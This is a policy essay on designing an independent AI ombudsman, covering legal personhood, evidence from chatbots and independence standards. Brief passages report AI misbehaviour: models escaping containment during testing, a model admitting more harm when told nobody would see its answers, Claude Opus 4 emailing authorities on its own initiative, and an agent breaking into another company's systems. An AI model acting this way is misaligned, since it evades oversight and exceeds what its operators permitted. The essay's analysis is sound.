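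The companies may have a good defence. The Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of systems and models that are not yet on the market, and lawyers have pointed out that the incidents happened during testing. But MLex (2026) notes that the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The companies never chose to test on Hugging Face or anyone else, so the exemption protects them much better if the exclusion depends on what the tester planned than if it depends on where the system acts.

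Whether the models had been released might also matter. One of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). But Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the agents' activity to it, and the main model was never meant for release. Anthropic says its evaluations were of a kind it regularly runs before releasing a model, which fits the exemption better. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

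A review body could avoid part of this dispute because it could find that a company had missed warnings, and should respond to them better, without showing that anyone had broken the AI Act. But the law establishing the body would have to cover research and testing clearly, or the same dispute would arise.

### A chatbot that says someone has altered it

Suppose the chatbot in Leeds had also told the woman, "They secretly altered me on Tuesday." She would understandably be alarmed, and might take this as a confession. She would be the complainant, whether or not AI systems could ever file complaints themselves, and an investigator would have to decide how much weight to give the chatbot's statement as evidence.

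A model's own testimony would have some value as evidence, because the model receives its system prompt as text and can sometimes repeat it. But the model has no memory of being an earlier version, and it normally cannot see the company's approval records. It may also go along with a user's leading question.

Grok's replies in May 2025 were partly right. Before xAI explained what had happened, Grok wrote in a reply to Fortune (2025) that its creators had explicitly directed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. xAI then confirmed that someone had inserted an instruction on a political topic, but denied approving it. Grok had no way to check that denial. When it later blamed "some rogue employee" in a reply to a user, it may just have been repeating xAI's announcement.

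Three months later, Grok's statements were much less useful. X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, and Grok told users this was because it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. It also gave other explanations, including technical bugs and X's rules on hateful conduct. According to AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, it told a reporter that a July update had loosened its filters. Musk replied that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok did not know the reason. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports that nobody gave an official explanation, so the public had no records against which to check Grok's explanations or Musk's.

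In experiments, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 about harm it might have done, and it was more likely to admit some when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An investigator could not safely rely on a model's account of itself if that account changed depending on who the model believed would read it.

If the records in Leeds showed that nothing had changed on Tuesday, the chatbot's statement would be false. That is a fault in accuracy, and the system would still pass the identity test. It would also pass if the records showed an update that the provider had announced properly. It would fail if they showed an edit that nobody had approved, but the proof would come from the edit history, not from the chatbot's statement.

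Checking need not take long. The provider could produce the version record and the system prompts for that week. It could also check whether the digital fingerprint of the model's files, which changes if anyone alters them, still matches the one it took at release. One strange reply might justify only these checks. If dozens of users reported the same story on the same day, the body should investigate further, though the users might have copied the question from one another.

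A chatbot's denial would be no better as evidence, because anyone able to tamper with its system prompt could add a line telling it to say that nothing had changed.

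## Who may complain if AI systems are not legal persons

AI systems have no standing to complain, though their users may. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that lawmakers and courts have classed AI systems as objects wherever they have ruled on the question. Objects lack legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights or duties in law. People disagree sharply about whether AI systems should ever become legal persons, but a review body could start work before they agree.

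### Why an inquiry does not need AI personhood

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for this, but it would run roughly as follows:

1. An inquiry needs a complainant, a respondent who must answer the complaint, and a subject to examine.
2. Only the complainant and the respondent need legal standing.
3. People and companies can fill both of those roles.
4. So the review body can examine the AI system as a thing.

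In Leeds, the patient would be the complainant and the provider would be the respondent. The chatbot would be the subject of the complaint, much like a faulty meter in a case before an energy ombudsman.

An inquiry needs less than the first premise requires. An own-initiative investigation has no complainant, and the NTSB's accident investigations have no adverse parties, but both have something to examine. Correcting the premise therefore makes the conclusion easier to reach.

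The second premise uses "standing" loosely. A complainant needs the right to be heard, but a respondent needs legal personhood, because there is no point in recommending that something pay compensation if it cannot own money. The lock ring in the seaplane crash could be examined without either. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, describes standing as a construction that helps courts work efficiently by settling whose grievances they must hear. If so, a review body can examine a chatbot without implying anything about what the chatbot is, and legislators could give standing to something that isn't human if they found it useful, as some lawyers have urged for trees and rivers. The argument therefore shows that a review body does not need AI personhood, but not that AI personhood is impossible or unwise.

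The third premise is the weakest, because sometimes there may be no respondent. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, borrows two examples from researchers at Google DeepMind: an "escaped AI" that acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan AI" whose owner has disappeared. Suppose a small firm sets an agent to work on rented servers and then goes bankrupt, and the agent keeps sending people invoices. The review body could ask the hosting company to shut the agent down and publish an account of what went wrong, but it might find nobody left to compensate the people who paid.

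A case may also have no complainant if only the AI system itself might have suffered. This cannot happen while the remit covers only transparency, user dependency and system integrity, because all three concern what a provider told people or how its system affected them. It would happen as soon as someone asked the body to consider a model's own interests.

### Animals, future generations and casks of wine

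In the mid-2010s the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal welfare organisation, asked New York courts to release two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. It used habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention, so it had to argue that chimpanzees were legal persons. According to Ehrett's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), the appeal court refused because chimpanzees could not bear legal duties.

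Austrian law lets an official take the treatment of animals to court without settling whether animals are legal persons. Each Austrian state must appoint an animal protection ombudsperson, under a statute reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 41 TSchG Tierschutzombudsperson*. The ombudsperson is a party to administrative cases under the laws on animal protection and animal transport, including cases that can end in a penalty. He or she may read every file, demand relevant information, and appeal as far as the country's highest administrative court. In criminal prosecutions for cruelty, the ombudsperson has only the right to read the file. The term is five years, and nobody may give the ombudsperson instructions.

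Animals hold none of these rights. The highest administrative court held in *RS Vwgh 2009/1/23 2008/02/0204* (2009) that the ombudsman represented the interests of animal protection as a public official and held no individual rights either. The ombudsman therefore could not appeal to the court then, except to defend procedural rights such as access to files. Legislators have since added an express right of appeal.

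*Tätigkeitsbericht NÖ Tierschutzombudsperson 2024* (Giefing, 2025) describes a year of this work in Lower Austria. The ombudsperson or the office's lawyer argued for animal protection at 67 court hearings. The office objected to the outcome of six penalty cases, and the authority imposed a higher penalty in five of them. But the ombudsperson cannot give orders or enter premises, and taking part in so many cases leaves almost no time for other work.

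Austria's experience shows that an office can contest the treatment of beings that cannot complain, without anyone deciding that they are persons. In other ways, the Austrian ombudsperson is a poor template for the review body. Austrian law forbids cruelty to animals, which gives the ombudsperson a standard to argue from, but no comparable law defines the mistreatment of an AI model. The ombudsperson is also an advocate, whereas a review body has to be neutral between users and providers and could hardly stay neutral if it also spoke for the chatbot. For example, a user might want the old version of a model restored while the body argued for keeping the new one.

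The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* makes the Future Generations Commissioner a guardian of "the ability of future generations to meet their needs". The Commissioner can review whether a public body is taking account of the long-term effects of its work, require it to provide information, and publish recommendations. The part of the Act that creates the office sets out no route for individual complaints. The Commissioner's *Section 20 review* describes how Sophie Howe, the first Commissioner, used the review power in 2022 to examine the Welsh Government, holding more than 40 evidence sessions.

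A review body could copy the Welsh method of starting from an institution's conduct instead of a complaint. But the comparison between AI systems and future people fails when it comes to their interests. Future people will certainly be persons, and we can predict fairly well that they will need clean water and somewhere to live, while nobody can say with similar confidence that a model needs anything.

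American courts sometimes hear cases that are nominally against property, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) and a 1941 case against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". Alexander and colleagues explain that the wine had no standing. The procedure lets a court decide what happens to goods when their owner is absent or unknown, and the ruling binds everyone with an interest in them. Similarly, Alexander and colleagues say that when a river gains legal personhood, the person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river.

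The wine case fits the argument best, because the proceedings centred on a thing and only people had rights in it. Legislators might adapt the procedure for orphaned agents by letting a court take control of the servers when no owner comes forward. But the court in such a case decides who gets the property and does not investigate why a product changed, and an ombudsman has no power to seize anything.

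### State bans and public opinion

Legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four states have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho was first, in 2022, and North Dakota followed in 2023. Idaho's ban, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, also covers animals and "environmental elements" and appears in a chapter on who may be a party to a civil lawsuit. Tennessee's law of April 2026 excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

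Utah's ban is the most useful test for a review body because it defines its terms. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, and defined legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or any other person. *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (Counsel Stack, 2026) defines governmental entities to include courts and legislatures, but other state bodies only if they can adjudicate or make rules. An ombudsman who only made recommendations would probably fall outside that definition. Even if the ban applied, reading a chatbot's version history would not give the chatbot any rights. Letting chatbots file their own complaints would be riskier, since a right to have a complaint considered is arguably one of the rights the ban covers.

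The ban may not survive a legal challenge. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project asks a court to strike it down as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further than any of the four enacted laws. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it (Ohio Capital Journal, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). Under the bill, an AI system could not marry, own property, lead a company or bear liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). The bill would also rule out regarding any AI system as conscious or self-aware (Ehrett). It has not become law. The last committee hearing listed in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House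 Bill 469* (2025) was on 13 November 2025, when TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against it.

Claggett's aim suits a review body well because it would keep the provider answerable. The clause on consciousness could cause trouble. In April 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that emotion-like representations inside a model influenced its behaviour, though they cautioned that this did not show that the model felt anything. An investigator might need such research to explain why a companion app pleaded with users to stay, but a cautious official in Ohio might avoid it. An article in The Regulatory Review compares the bills to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the use of federal money to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96%, although the law had not banned the research. The comparison is only suggestive because, as the article notes,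 the AI bills do not restrict research funding.

The bans seem to reflect public opinion. In a June 2026 poll of registered American voters, 77% said that AI should always be a tool that humans control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Brakel (2026) cites the poll in *Should AIs be people too?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The poll does not show whether voters want an AI ombudsman, but one that appeared to speak for chatbots would start with little public support.

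According to Brakel, Pope Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences" and insisted that the people who design and deploy them must remain accountable.

### Responsibility, with and without AI persons

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes on AI ethics, objects to legal personhood for anything manufactured. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a peer to a human. If the law gave responsibility to something its owners could quickly copy, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". Brakel describes how a company could exploit this by setting up an AI entity, having it take risks the company would not take itself, and letting it fail when things went wrong.

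If a review body accepted a chatbot as the respondent, the provider might direct the patient in Leeds to an AI "person" with no money and no authority over the version history. Bryson's claim about peers is contestable, and much of the dispute over personhood depends on it. But the worry that companies could use their products to avoid responsibility is enough reason to keep the provider as respondent, even if that claim is wrong.

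Brensing has the opposite worry, that the more a system pursues goals and adapts on its own, the less its developer or operator really decides what it does. Holding them responsible then becomes a formality, and some harms may have no responsible party. Brensing proposes limited personhood through company law. Each AI system would work through an operating company with a fixed purpose, owned by a holding company that people control and that carries the ultimate liability. A pilot using limited companies in the EU is in development. Brensing does not claim that any system is conscious, and separates the question of what we owe to AI systems from how the law should assign responsibility.

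The gap is smaller for an ombudsman than for a court. A court in a negligence case has to find someone whose breach of duty caused the harm. An ombudsman can ask whether the provider tested the product sensibly, warned people and put things right, and can report that nobody was at fault. The gap would remain in cases like the orphaned agent. Brensing's structure could help there, since the holding company would still exist to answer for the agent. But the people who control the company could close it down, so legislators might do as well by requiring every agent to have a registered and insured owner.

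An AI agent in charge of a company's affairs might also file a complaint in the company's name. Companies are legal persons and would have standing to complain, and AI Frontiers points out that the state bans do not address whether a non-person can run one. A review body could deal with this by requiring a named human to authorise each company's complaint and answer for its accuracy.

### Complaints from models and on their behalf

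Suppose an AI agent that books travel for a firm fills in the review body's online form without being asked. It reports that its provider removed some of its safety instructions last week. The agent has no standing, so the body owes it no answer. The body should ask the firm whether it wants to adopt the complaint, as it would if a human assistant had done the same. If the firm declines, the body can still treat the report as a tip, though the investigator would need to check it against the provider's records before believing it.

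If the provider has promised that its agents contact outsiders only with the user's permission, the form may also be evidence that this agent has exceeded a stated limit, which is a separate fault and a matter of system integrity. The body would have to be careful about how much weight it gives to the number of forms it receives. Brakel warns that a company could create thousands or millions of near-identical AI systems overnight. A thousand forms from copies of one model might deserve little more weight than one.

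An AI model might report its provider's wrongdoing. Something close to this has already happened in tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described the model emailing the authorities about apparent fraud by its users, after its instructions had encouraged it to take the initiative. Suppose a model that its provider uses internally sends files to the review body, and the files show that staff deleted the results of a failed safety test. If the files are genuine, they support a serious complaint about transparency, whoever sent them. The investigator should demand the originals, because the model might have invented the files or a rival might have planted them.

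The body could not treat the model as a whistleblower, because laws on protected disclosure cover human insiders and a model has no job to lose. A provider that retrained the model to stop sending files would not be retaliating against anyone the law recognises. The provider might have a good reason to do this, since models can misread innocent situations and leak private information. But retraining might also destroy evidence, so the body should ask the provider to keep an unaltered copy of the model until the investigation ends.

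**A user complains on a model's behalf.** When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, some campaigners argued that this was cruel and violated the model's rights. More than a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet when Anthropic retired it, according to Brakel. The review body could accept the user's own grievances in such a complaint, such as broken promises about notice or the loss of a product they depended on. It would have to decline the part about cruelty to the model, because it would have no standard for judging it and no way to choose among people who claim to speak for the model but disagree about what it wants.

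Experience with animal welfare complaints suggests that some of these complaints would stem from other grievances. Giefing passed 131 tips about mistreated animals to the authorities in 2024, and notes that people sometimes allege mistreatment when their real grievance is a barking dog or a quarrel with a neighbour. Someone who complains that a model is suffering might similarly be unhappy about the price of a subscription.

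**A provider breaks a promise about a model.** In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the trained parameters of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they expressed, but did not commit to acting on them.

If Anthropic deleted one of those models, the body could treat this as an ordinary transparency complaint and check the company's public statement against its storage records. A researcher who had planned to study the old model or a customer who had chosen Anthropic because of the promise could complain. The body could find that Anthropic had misled people, but not that it had wronged the model. It might recommend a public correction, and restoration if a backup survived.

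An investigator could check the promise to interview models in the same way, because there should be a transcript. A vaguer statement, such as a company's claim to care about its models' welfare, would give the investigator almost nothing to test. If Anthropic held an interview, recorded a request and ignored it, it would have kept its promise, so the investigator could not uphold a complaint. Providers that promised nothing would be even less exposed to complaints. Enforcing promises would therefore be a poor way to protect models, even if they needed protecting.

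### Whether the body would lead to AI rights or ignore AI interests

Opponents of AI personhood might see the review body as a step towards it. The name alone could mislead people into imagining an ombudsman for AI systems like Austria's for animals. Offices also tend to gain powers. Under the original 2004 wording of the Austrian statute, the ombudsman was not a party to penalty proceedings, as the country's highest administrative court explained (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2009). Legislators later changed that, extended the role to animal transport in 2022, and added the express right of appeal.

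But each extension needed new legislation, and none gave an animal the right to complain. Legislators who feared a drift towards AI rights could specify in the review body's founding law that only people and organisations may complain, and that the body may not make findings about an AI system's interests. With those limits, the body should appeal to people who share Claggett's concerns, because it would hold companies to account for what their products do.

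The opposite objection is that if models did turn out to suffer, a body limited to checking whether providers had kept their promises would miss most of the harm. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. According to the same article, however, no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, and Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain".

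That objection is largely right, but it doesn't follow that the review body should take on the job of protecting models. That job would require a law defining mistreatment, and probably an advocate like the Austrian ombudsperson to invoke it. Neither would require legal personhood, as the legal treatment of animals shows. An ombudsman who invented the standard case by case would be making law on a question that scientists have not settled, and would probably lose the confidence of both providers and users.

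Legislators could keep the question open in other ways. The Regulatory Review proposes that bans on AI personhood expire after ten years unless renewed, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review. It also points to Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which gives advice as the science develops. The same measures would work for the limits on a review body. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found that legislators drafted the current bills with little input from experts on AI or consciousness, so a standing advisory committee would be an improvement whatever it concluded.

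In the meantime, the review body could ask providers to keep copies of the models they retire, to preserve evidence for users who may complain after a model is withdrawn. The models would also still exist if researchers later found that some of them had interests.

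## Independence and structure

A body that tells companies their release notes were wrong, and tells ministers that a regulator ignored the complaints, will annoy people with the power to weaken it. Its founding law could call it independent and still let a minister choose its head, cut its budget and hold back its reports. Checking each of those powers separately is more useful than asking whether the body is independent.

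The Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), or Venice Principles, are a good yardstick. The Commission advises the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, on constitutional matters. In 2019 a committee report to the Council's Parliamentary Assembly expressed concern that ombudsmen in many member states had faced threats, and the Assembly endorsed the 25 principles that October.

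### Seven things to check

The standards in this table are the Commission's. The questions illustrate how someone might apply them to an AI review body.

| Part of independence | Standard in the Venice Principles | Question for an AI review body |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A firm basis in law, preferably in the constitution | Could a minister close it or narrow its remit without a new law? |
| Appointment and removal | Open competition, then preferably election by more than a bare majority of parliament; removal only for incapacity or misconduct, by at least as large a majority | Does anyone it might criticise choose or dismiss its head? |
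| Term | Longer than the appointing body's own; preferably a single term of at least seven years | Will the head need somebody's favour to stay in the job? |
| Budget | Enough for the work; the ombudsman drafts it; no cut during the year unless other state institutions face one too | Could a ministry or provider withhold money after a critical report? |
| Staff and conflicts of interest | The ombudsman recruits the staff; no incompatible activities while in office; a code of ethics | Do investigators own shares in a provider, or hope to work for one? |
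| Choice of investigations | No instructions from any authority; power to act on its own initiative | Can anyone make it drop a case? |
| Freedom to publish | A public report to parliament every year, and others when the ombudsman sees fit | Can a minister or provider delay or edit a report? |

Two of the less obvious protections would be important for AI. The ombudsman and decision-making staff are immune from legal action over their official work, even after they leave, so a wealthy provider could not sue an investigator personally over a finding. Auditors may check that the office's spending was lawful but may not question its priorities. Otherwise a government could use the audit to punish the office for an expensive and unwelcome investigation.

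The standards have drawbacks. If parliament needs a two-thirds vote to elect the ombudsman, the governing party cannot install an ally on its own, but the opposition can leave the post empty. The founding law should therefore let a deputy run the office until the parties agree.

The Commission wrote the principles for offices that oversee governments and public services, and the principles guard mainly against political interference. They restrict what an ombudsman can do during the term but set no rules about jobs before or after it. This gap is serious where the companies under investigation can pay much more than the public sector.

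NASA's test of independence covers some of what the Venice standards leave out. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. The paper calls this technical, managerial and financial independence. A review body could meet every Venice standard and still lack technical independence if it had to rely on the provider's own tests.

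### Four possible structures

**A statutory ombudsman reporting to parliament** comes closest to the Venice Principles. Parliament would elect the head, approve the budget and receive the reports. The main threat would be a government with a secure majority, which could repeal the law or, less visibly, freeze the budget. If complaints doubled while the budget stayed the same, the office would have half as much to spend on each. Providers would have less direct influence, though they could challenge the office's jurisdiction in court and lobby legislators to narrow its remit.

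**A unit inside a regulator** would be cheaper to set up and could use the regulator's powers to demand data. Owen's Canadian ombudsperson and New York City's proposed oversight office both take this form. The head of the regulator could weaken the unit by moving its investigators to enforcement work or by discouraging findings that made the regulator look slow. Legislators could give the unit its own budget, a head elected by parliament and the right to publish without permission, but it would then effectively be a separate ombudsman housed within the regulator.

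**An industry-funded scheme with a statutory basis** would resemble the Australian schemes that companies must join to get a licence. The companies could not leave, but they could try to influence the rules, for instance by pressing for a narrow definition of an eligible complaint or using seats on the scheme's board to hold down fees. The minister who approved the scheme could also allow this.

Such a scheme would be much weaker if companies could choose among several ombudsmen. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes roughly this kind of competition for safety certification. AI developers could opt in to oversight by one of several private bodies authorised by the government, and in return would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that competition would let different approaches prove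 themselves, and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Even if competition works for certification, it suits complaints badly, because the company would choose the ombudsman and the complainant would have to accept the choice. Lenient ombudsmen would therefore attract the most companies.

**A private foundation** could start next month because it needs no legislation, but it would also be the easiest structure to weaken. Large donors could steer it towards their own concerns. Providers could stop funding it or refuse to cooperate, and it could not compel anyone to hand over a version history.

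Rosenbacke and colleagues defend starting with voluntary oversight. Their example is the clearing house that New York's banks ran in the days when the country had no central bank. It inspected its own members, made the results public and threw out any bank that failed. Statutory supervision came later. But a bank presumably had much to lose from expulsion, whereas an AI provider could leave a voluntary complaints scheme and suffer little more than bad publicity. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers could put more pressure on providers by refusing to deal with those that avoid supervision. They concede that this would bind only providers willing to take part, and that lasting oversight needs a statute.

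The remit described here depends on records that only providers hold, so the statutory ombudsman seems the best of the four options. A foundation could still test the demand for an ombudsman while legislators decide.

### Separating who pays from who evaluates

The Venice Principles assume that the ombudsman has a public budget. Making AI companies pay would spare taxpayers the cost, but the body would then depend on the companies it investigates for its budget.

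Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for independent verification organisations in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. These are licensed bodies of experts that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. They act as auditors and do not take complaints, but they have the same reason to please whoever pays them. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in seeing the field grow, but their argument about money does not depend on that interest.

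AI companies now mostly choose and pay their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk. An AI evaluator who wants repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient.

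The researchers would divide the work between two offices. An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified. A fund administrator, housed in the oversight body but governed separately, would collect money from the companies and choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither companies nor evaluators would have a role in governing the fund. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not choose the replacement.

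Collecting the money would take legislation. Companies would have to pay in advance, and the administrator could take legal action against those that did not. Fees would depend on the expected workload, including how many model families a company has, how much it changes them and how complex the assessment is. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees, and an independent auditor would check the accounts each year.

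Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their products. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a firm at the firm's expense. By contrast, clothing brands join the International Accord on factory safety voluntarily, and Meta's Oversight Board is funded by a trust that Meta chooses to top up, so both arrangements depend on the companies' continued goodwill.

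The researchers' main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The law requires those companies and stockbrokers to fund it. This precedent fits an ombudsman even better than it fits the evaluators, because the compulsory fees pay for the PCAOB itself, while companies still hire and pay their own auditors. It shows that a levy can support a watchdog, but it does not show whether auditors can be assigned through a common fund.

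**Distributing it.** The administrator would divide the fund into five accounts:

- ordinary evaluations
- a protected reserve for repeat tests, retests and incidents
- grants for training and better methods
- public reporting of overall results
- administration and oversight

Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the test. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, and would spread the work among the qualified bidders. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed each agreed stage, without needing to see their findings. The fee would not depend on whether the result was favourable or how many faults the evaluator found.

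An AI ombudsman could copy most of the collection rules. It could not copy much of the distribution, since its work would depend on the complaints it received, but it could use a similar committee to hire outside evaluators for difficult cases. The protected reserve would be particularly useful. For example, finding out which training change made GPT-4o flatter its users might require retraining the model several times, and the body could pay for that from the reserve without asking providers for more money halfway through investigating one of them.

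The body would also have to decide what to base its levy on. A fee for each complaint would charge careless providers more, but it would give the body a financial reason to accept weak complaints. A levy based on the number of users in the country would avoid that problem, but providers of the same size would pay the same amount regardless of how satisfied their customers were.

Under any compulsory levy, some of the pressure on the review body would come from whoever approves its budget instead of from the companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members the president appoints, approves the PCAOB's budget. A parliamentary committee could approve the review body's levy for several years at a time, so that no single report would put the next year's funding at risk.

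### The term sheet of October 2026

Rosenbacke and colleagues have published a term sheet, or outline for discussion, for an independent private body. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The body would ask AI companies and others three questions: who inside the organisation can say no to a dangerous decision, who outside checks it, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. Each answer would need to include a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop the work that someone had already used or tested. An organisation that had never used or tested such a power could say so.

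The body would publish the answers and its reasoned judgement of each. It would show the organisation the judgement before publication and print the organisation's response alongside it, unchanged. The body would not regulate, set standards, evaluate models, inspect their trained parameters, certify safety or issue ratings. It would not take complaints either, so it could not help the patient in Leeds, though an ombudsman could start from the name of the person who approved a change.

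The body would have five to seven members, including one each from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and a sector that uses AI. The members would choose their own chair, and no laboratory or fund that the body judges could have a seat.

The body's independence depends on who can remove its members and who pays them. Under the term sheet, members would serve fixed three-year terms and draw their pay from a common pool, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. This would keep companies and governments out of dismissals, but the proposal still falls short of the Venice Principles. Three years is less than half the Principles' recommended minimum for a single term. The term sheet also lists no grounds for removal, so on a body of five, three members could remove a colleague they find difficult. It doesn't say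 who would appoint the first members, which may be the most important decision.

Participating laboratories and investors would pay into the pool, with two years of funding committed before the first judgement. No contributor could supply more than 20%, so the body would need at least five. The cap makes sense for a voluntary body, which could collapse if one large donor left, but less sense for a compulsory levy, which no company could legally stop paying. If one provider had half the users, capping its share of the levy at a fifth would shift much of its bill to smaller rivals.

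Under the sunset clause, the body would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years, and would announce this publicly. That is an honest way to end an experiment, but it would let companies close the body by all refusing to take part. An ombudsman's sunset clause should instead depend on whether the public uses the office. Parliament might review the office after five years and close it or merge it with another if few people had brought complaints that other bodies could not handle.

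### Google's council, Britain's institute and Ireland's AI Office

**Google's advisory council lasted nine days.** Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees called for the removal of one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned, and Google scrapped the council on 4 April.

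People still disagree about whether James should have been a member. Some thought her appointment discredited the council, and others thought that a company used by both conservatives and liberals should hear from both. But Google had chosen the members and set their task, and it could dissolve the council whenever it became embarrassing. An ombudsman elected by parliament might provoke the same disagreement but would remain in office.

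**Ministers changed the remit of the UK's AI Security Institute without a vote.** They created it without legislation in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it in February 2025. Rost counts two changes of mandate in those 15 months, first a move from broad AI safety towards national security and then the formal adoption of that narrower role under the new name. These could equally be one change made in two steps. The new remit left bias, discrimination and wider social harms outside the institute's scope.

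The narrower focus may well have been sensible for an institute whose strength is technical testing, but ministers made the change easily. They could just as quickly remove user dependency from the remit of an AI ombudsman set up the same way. Rost adds that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses the institute early access to a model. A review body that was free to publish refusals could at least embarrass the companies responsible.

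**Ireland's AI Office has been formally independent from the start.** The office coordinates the regulators that enforce the EU's AI Act in Ireland. According to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*, the Irish parliament's Joint Committee on AI asked in December 2025 for the office to be independent enough to prevent conflicts between the state's own use of AI and its support for regulators. In February 2026 the government published an outline of the law, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). It proposed a "new statutory independent body" under the department's remit.

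In May, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission warned that the planned oversight might not be independent enough (*Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation*, 2026). On 9 June, the Oireachtas committee on AI demanded a standalone state agency with its own budget and technical experts, instead of a unit of the department. According to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026), the worry is that a department responsible for promoting enterprise might have trouble enforcing rules against businesses.

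Ten days later the government published the bill. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for Irish legislators, describes the office as an independent statutory entity. February's outline had already proposed a statutory body, so this was not entirely the committee's doing. The argument was probably more about how much control the department would keep. The government appointed the chairwoman and board in August (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026).

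Government appointments are normal for an office that coordinates regulators, but they would be a worse choice for an ombudsman, because an ombudsman might have to investigate a complaint that those regulators had failed. The phrase "under the remit" also needs defining, since it could mean only that a minister answers questions about the office in parliament, or that the department controls the office's funding.

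### Experts who used to work for the companies

Even a well-designed office would need people who can interpret training records, and many of them have worked for an AI company or would like to. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of leading AI companies. They cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, who often share friends and ideas about which risks matter. An investigator with no shares in a company and no plans to return to it might still believe a former colleague too readily. Someone who resigned in protest may have the opposite bias and be too ready to believe the worst.

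The objection is strongest for the hardest cases. Working out why an agent broke into another company's systems might well require someone who has trained a leading model, whereas a careful investigator and a competent software engineer without that experience can compare release notes with a version history.

One response is to keep people off cases in which they have a stake. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators who own shares in the company, or whose close relatives do, which would rule out many former employees. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a cooling-off period between working for the supervisor and working for a laboratory. For a review body, this might mean that recruits wait two years before investigating a former employer, and that departing investigators wait a year before joining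 a provider they investigated.

Longer bans would be safer but would deter good candidates, because a year is a long time to be away from AI. The body might have to pay people during the gap. A ban would also do little about shared assumptions, which may outlast any cooling-off period.

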